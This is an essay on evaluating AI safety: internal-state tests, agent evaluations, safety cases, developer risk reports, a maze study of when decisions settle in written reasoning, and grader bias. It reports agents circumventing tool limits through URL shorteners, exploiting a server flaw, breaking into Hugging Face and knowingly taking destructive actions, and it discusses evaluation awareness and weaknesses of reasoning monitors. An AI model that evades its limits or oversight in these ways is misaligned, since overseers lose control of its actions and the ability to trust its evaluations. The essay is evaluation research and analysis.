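In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a predictor designed to explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. It could still cause harm if people acted on bad answers or connected it to software that carried out whatever actions it predicted would work.

### Activations, tools and memory

The camera comparison also shows what examining internal states could add. Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief could take the diamond and put up a screen with a picture of it. A perfect predictor of the camera's images would show a diamond whether or not the real one had been stolen, so its predictions alone wouldn't reveal the theft. But the predictor may represent the theft internally, because it needs information about the screen to predict the images.

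People who think internal states matter recommend looking for representations connected with harm, then editing them to test whether the model uses them. Evaluators should predict the effect of each edit beforehand and compare the actual effect with that of an unrelated edit of the same size. Asking the model what it was thinking can't replace these tests while self-reports remain unreliable.

For agents, the model is only one part of what needs testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. A shortened web address is harmless as text but matters because of how the tool treats it, so a judge who read only Claude's words could easily overlook it. In other cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or used a basic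 software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact. In a far more serious case in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation.

Small failure rates also add up over an agent's many steps, as they do in long calculations. An agent with memory can leave itself a note in one session and act on it in another. Evaluators will miss this if they start each test session with an empty memory.

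The same model can also behave differently in different products. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A test of the underlying model doesn't cover these replies. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared in agent tests. Anthropic ran those tests without the safeguards it adds to its products, so they measure what the model would do if the safeguards failed, not how often the product would help a criminal.

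### What developers report now

Many engineers in safety-critical industries organise their evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers must connect each test to a claim, so critics can see which claims fail if a test is misleading.

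Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows a similar plan. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with experience from earlier models, experience from training deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the training these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. One limitation is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. That could weaken several claims at once, because the same set of tests can support more than one of them.

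Interpretability is used mainly to assess the models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers chose the labels, and a feature may also respond to other things. To find the features that matter for a particular output, Anthropic uses gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's effect from how sharply the output would change if the feature changed slightly. The estimate can suggest which features to edit, but it doesn't replace editing them and checking how the output changes.

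The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from its internal analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, clearer instructions will do little to stop it, though they may be enough for a model that doesn't know that deleting a folder, for example, is forbidden. Evaluators could also distinguish the two cases from behaviour by repeating the task with the rule stated plainly. The internal evidence is most useful when they can't rerun the situation or when the model would recognise the second version as a test.

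In recent cards, developers also treat models' awareness of being tested as a problem for the results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and it warns in its card for Mythos 5 that a model can be aware of a test without writing about it. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, and judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low.

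Assessment has also moved earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. An assessment that begins when a model is ready for release would come too late if an agent breaks out during training.

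### When the reasoning comes after the decision

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning needs no access to activations and may catch plans before the model carries them out. This works only if the reasoning is readable and the plan appears in it early enough. If reward training doesn't penalize divergence from the reference model, nothing in the training directly keeps the reasoning readable. Training against the monitor could make it less reliable, since a model might score better by writing less incriminating text without changing its behavior.

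*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured when decisions form. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers stopped it at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose immediately. They counted a decision as settled at the first point after which the preferred direction never changed.

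Half of all decisions had settled by 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 cases the model also explicitly committed to a direction in the text, and in all but one its preference had settled before it wrote the commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. A monitor that relied on stated decisions would therefore usually miss the point at which the preference settled. But the researchers found this by sampling continuations of partial texts, without reading any activations, so defenders of behavioural testing can use the same method.

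The study takes its name from a second measurement. The researchers trained probes to read the model's position, and whether it held the key and the door was open. They estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it usually made. The belief–action gap is the expected value lost by not choosing the best move under those beliefs:

R = max over moves of E[value after the move] − E[value after the chosen move].

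Suppose the probes indicate an 80% chance that the agent is in the left corridor and a 20% chance that it is in the right one. Going up has a value of 1 from the left corridor and 0 from the right, and going down has a value of 0 from the left and 1 from the right. The best single move is up, with an expected value of 0.8. Going down has an expected value of 0.2, so the gap between the two moves is 0.6.

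Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act before reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes identified its position less accurately after reasoning, with exact accuracy falling from 35% to 13% on positions left out of their training. The researchers conclude that reasoning made actions fit the available information better without making that information more precise. This conclusion is tentative because the estimated values predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the larger gap before reasoning may therefore come from bad estimates of what the model valued. The probes also used only three tokens, so the position may have been represented elsewhere.

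In three individual failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when questioned separately, that the way was blocked. An agent can have the right information and still act badly without any hidden aim. So even if a safety monitor finds that a model represents an action as forbidden, the model may still take that action.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the decisions. When they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its confidence in the move it eventually made was below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases if that confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. So reasoning written after a decision has settled can still affect it. Editing the model's activations had much less effect. Near the end of the reasoning, a probe could predict quite well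 how decided the model was, but pushing activations there along a direction linked to a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

Okcu and colleagues warn that these failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information. When answering, it could still attend to hundreds of earlier, unedited tokens. But in this study of one model in one simple maze, people could control behaviour far more through the text than through the activations. An evaluator with limited resources would have learned more about the model's decisions from partial texts than from the edits.

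### How much a clean internal reading is worth

Finding nothing inside a model is reassuring only if the search would probably have found something. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If their method detects half of such aims and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

If the method detects only one hidden aim in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has one only from 10% to about 9%. Nobody knows the true detection rate. Researchers can measure it on models they have trained to have hidden aims, but an aim that arose by accident during ordinary training may be harder to find.

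Current tools also miss much of a model's computation. The Jacobian lens covers a small part of the activations, and it missed the character count that Claude used to place line breaks. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer can't show what happens only in other layers. A dangerous computation might be spread over many layers, or take a form that no existing tool translates into words. An internal search therefore supports a claim such as "we found no sign of these 28 concepts" much better than "the model has no hidden aim". Behavioural tests detect harm whatever its mechanism, but only in the situations that somebody thought to try. It is worth using both methods because they can fail for different reasons.

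People and models with an interest in the result handle both kinds of evidence. Developers often use their own models to grade transcripts. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a test of whether Claude graders gave higher scores when told that Claude had written a transcript. The bias was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and more noticeable for Haiku 4.5. The test measured favouritism, but graders can also share a blind spot with the model they grade. If both treat a harmful shortcut as acceptable, the grader will pass it regardless of which model it is told wrote the transcript. If five reviewers each miss 20% of problems, the chance that all five miss the same one is about 0.03% (0.2^5) when their errors are independent, but 20% when they are copies with the same blind spot.

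The August risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which raises the same difficulty. Outside testers are a better check. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also questioned the risk report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

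Even when outsiders test a model, the developer may still decide what the results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then judges for itself whether the model has crossed a threshold. He tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but objects to Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. That estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2. For biological risks, thezvi asks what result would have triggered the next threshold. Unless developers state that in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a test could have led to a different decision.
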